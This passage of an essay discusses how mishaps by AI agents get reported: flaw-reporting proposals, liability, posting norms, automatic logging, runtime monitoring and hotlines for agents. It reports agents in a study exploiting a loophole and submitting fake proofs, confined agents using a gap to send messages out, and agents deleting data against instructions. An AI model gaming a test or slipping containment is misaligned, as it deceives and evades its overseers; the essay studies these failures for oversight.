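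The plan is mainly for researchers. Longpre and Appel (2025) present it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* as a call for developers to invest in what independent investigators need. Someone who tests an agent on purpose can plan to follow the rules, but the photographer discovered her flaw when it harmed her. She probably doesn't fear a lawsuit from the vendor, so a safe harbour would do little to help her. The standard form and the coordination centre would help her more. The proposal could also help her indirectly if it makes reporting a flaw seem skilled and useful.

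A user whose agent has harmed somebody else needs more protection. The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating reporting from liability, as Denmark's hospital law did by keeping staff reports out of investigations of patients' complaints. If the same rule covered agents, a vendor could not quote the photographer's admission about backups when she asked for compensation, and she could not quote the vendor's confidential analysis of the fault. Both could still use the log, the contract and anything they learned by other means.

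This would put injured people at a disadvantage, because the vendor's analysis might be the best evidence that it knew about a fault and did nothing. A fair rule would probably have to let a court see the analysis in serious cases, and then companies would write it more cautiously. SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Its organisers are counting on security teams' existing habit of sharing information, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The proposal is still a draft, so companies have yet to show what they will report when the details are embarrassing.

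### Norms for people who post and people who reply

Some people will always prefer to post in public because it can bring a quick fix, as Railway's repair showed. Their posts will be more useful and less likely to attract scorn if they state what they asked for, what permissions the agent had and what it did, and separate facts from guesses. They should also mention missing backups or disabled prompts, since readers will ask about them anyway. They should disclose anything they are selling and, if the lost data is later recovered, add a correction at the top of the original post.

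Agents' explanations of their mishaps need particular caution. Ezell and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its output, and an apology it writes afterward is no better evidence. The log of commands is more reliable than either. If the mishap exposed a weakness attackers could use, like the over-powerful token in Crane's case, it is safer to tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem.

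Readers can help by checking whether somebody has already given the advice they are about to give. One comment about backups is useful, but more comments saying the same thing only add to the poster's discomfort. Moderators could pin the best one and remove comments that only call the poster an idiot, while leaving criticism of what the poster did so that other users still see the warning. Readers and moderators should take particular care with the first person to describe a strange event.

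Journalists can usually leave out a private individual's name, but they also need to check the agent's messages for it, since one message revealed the September developer's first name. They could also follow up when the vendor replies or the data is recovered. A headline about a "confession" will get more readers than one about a token's permissions, but the article can still explain the permissions.

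Before a vendor answers "user error", it should look up how many other customers have made the same error, even if that answer may well be right. A clearer help page may be enough if one person in three years has pointed an agent at the wrong disk, but if 300 people do it every month, the disk selection screen probably needs work, however careless each of them was. This is the substitution test that hospitals use, except that a vendor can apply it with real numbers. Abdelwahab's post for Railway is a good model because it explained which of the company's choices had made the deletion worse and what the company had changed.

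The vendor also holds a log that could make the user look foolish. Even if the user's post is unfair, the vendor should not publish any of the log without the user's consent. Doing so even once might help the vendor win the argument but deter thousands of other customers from complaining.

Organisations can make it more normal to admit failure by publishing accounts of their own. In 2026, Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI published a pair of reports on the same failure, which lets readers compare the accounts and notice where they differ. But an organisation can share the blame among its staff, spend a week on the wording, and perhaps gain a reputation for honesty. Someone who posts alone on the evening they lost a year of work has none of these advantages. A vendor could provide some of them by publishing its analysis next to the user's account, with the name removed if the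 user prefers.

### Automatic logging

If people are reluctant to report mishaps, vendors could have the software look for signs of trouble, such as a mass deletion followed by a user typing "stop" several times. This would catch failures that users never notice or are too embarrassed to mention. SAFE's draft would have members preserve the prompts, commands and permissions from incidents. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when an agent handles money or buys things.

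Large providers already have much of the technology to monitor or control AI systems while people are using them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to do this and finds that 15 rely on technology in commercial use. Ansari also points out that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

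The rarer mishaps are, the more privacy users lose for each one detected. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes wrong, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of normal sessions. In a million sessions, it would find 900 mishaps and raise 19,980 false alarms. For each mishap found, staff would have to look at about 22 ordinary sessions, including any emails and bank details in them. Keeping the logs longest for agents that handle money would also give thieves more time to steal the logs they would most want.

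The detector would still miss failures of open-weight models on users' own computers, and any session for which the vendor stores no data. Unwanted deletions would also be hard to detect unless the user objected during the session, since the log would not show that someone found an empty folder three weeks later.

Asking users about possible mishaps would solve part of the reporting problem. When an agent deletes 3,000 files, the product could ask the user whether that was intended and offer a button for sending a report. No employee would need to read the session unless the user agreed, and answering a question would feel less like confessing to a mistake. The message would annoy people if it appeared after every small deletion, so the product would have to show it only after unusual ones.

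### Hotlines for agents

In September 2026, two hotlines opened through which AI agents can report other agents. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) links them to a series of incidents in which agents misbehaved. InternetUA describes how they work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built one for agents with restricted internet access, which can often only fetch web pages. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, so the request itself delivers the report. The other site, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full access, which can file a report with a one-line command and choose to make it public. People can also file reports there.

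There is some evidence that agents would use reporting channels. In a Google DeepMind study that InternetUA summarises, researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems. After one agent found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. But about a quarter of the agents turned against the cheats. They checked the fake proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organisers. They eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When they got no support, they told humans about the cheating through a tool meant for reporting software bugs.

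Those agents were reporting what other agents had done. Most of the mishaps that people describe online involve a single agent making a mistake, often with no sign of it in the output. Yue's agent could hardly have reported violating her instruction to wait, because compaction had removed that instruction from its context. An agent that confused two cameras' file names would have the same problem. The hotlines are better suited to large groups of agents, where one may have information that another lacks.

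They also raise a privacy problem. An agent that tells an outside website about its user's project is sending that person's information to strangers, perhaps without permission, and many users would call that a mishap. Greenblatt's method also depends on a gap that lets a confined agent send text out, which agents had earlier exploited to write messages on a German wiki. A company that closes the gap to contain its agents will also cut off the hotline. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) raises a related worry about what agents might do if they regularly monitor one another.

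Some reports will also be hard to use. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and called them "vaguely coherent". One came from an agent whose operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Hotlines for AI agents also attracted mockery, according to the headline of *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*. Ridicule shouldn't reduce the number of reports from agents, since they have no reputation to lose, but it could make recipients less inclined to read them.

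### False reports, floods and excuses

An easy and protected channel would attract some false reports. A competitor could stage a deletion, or a user could invent one to get a refund. The vendor can check a report against its own copy of the log, and faking a consistent session is much harder than writing a convincing post. An independent body can't do this check without the vendor's help, so it should describe unchecked reports as allegations. A false report in a private queue may waste an engineer's afternoon, but it does less damage than a false story on X, which can frighten away customers before the company has had time to reply.

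Private channels offer little to people who want publicity, but rewards could give people another reason to stage mishaps. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports, which seems harmless when editors check each one against published sources. Paying users for each deletion they report would be unwise, because anyone can make an agent delete a folder of worthless files.

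Volume is a bigger difficulty. If a popular agent brought in 5,000 reports a day and each took five minutes to read, the vendor would need about 52 people working eight-hour days to read them. Agents that file their own reports could make this much worse. Software can group reports by version and by the commands in the log, so that staff read a few from each group. Staff shouldn't discard reports of little harm, because these may share a cause with serious failures. They would do better to prioritize reports that don't fit any known group.

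Keeping a report confidential and out of court doesn't excuse negligence, though critics may also worry that it would. A channel would excuse negligence if reporting wiped out the consequences of what the person did, as the FAA's original waiver could. If only the report is protected, the couples whose wedding pictures the photographer lost could still demand their money back. Their lawyer could still ask her whether she had kept a backup, but couldn't get the answer from her report.
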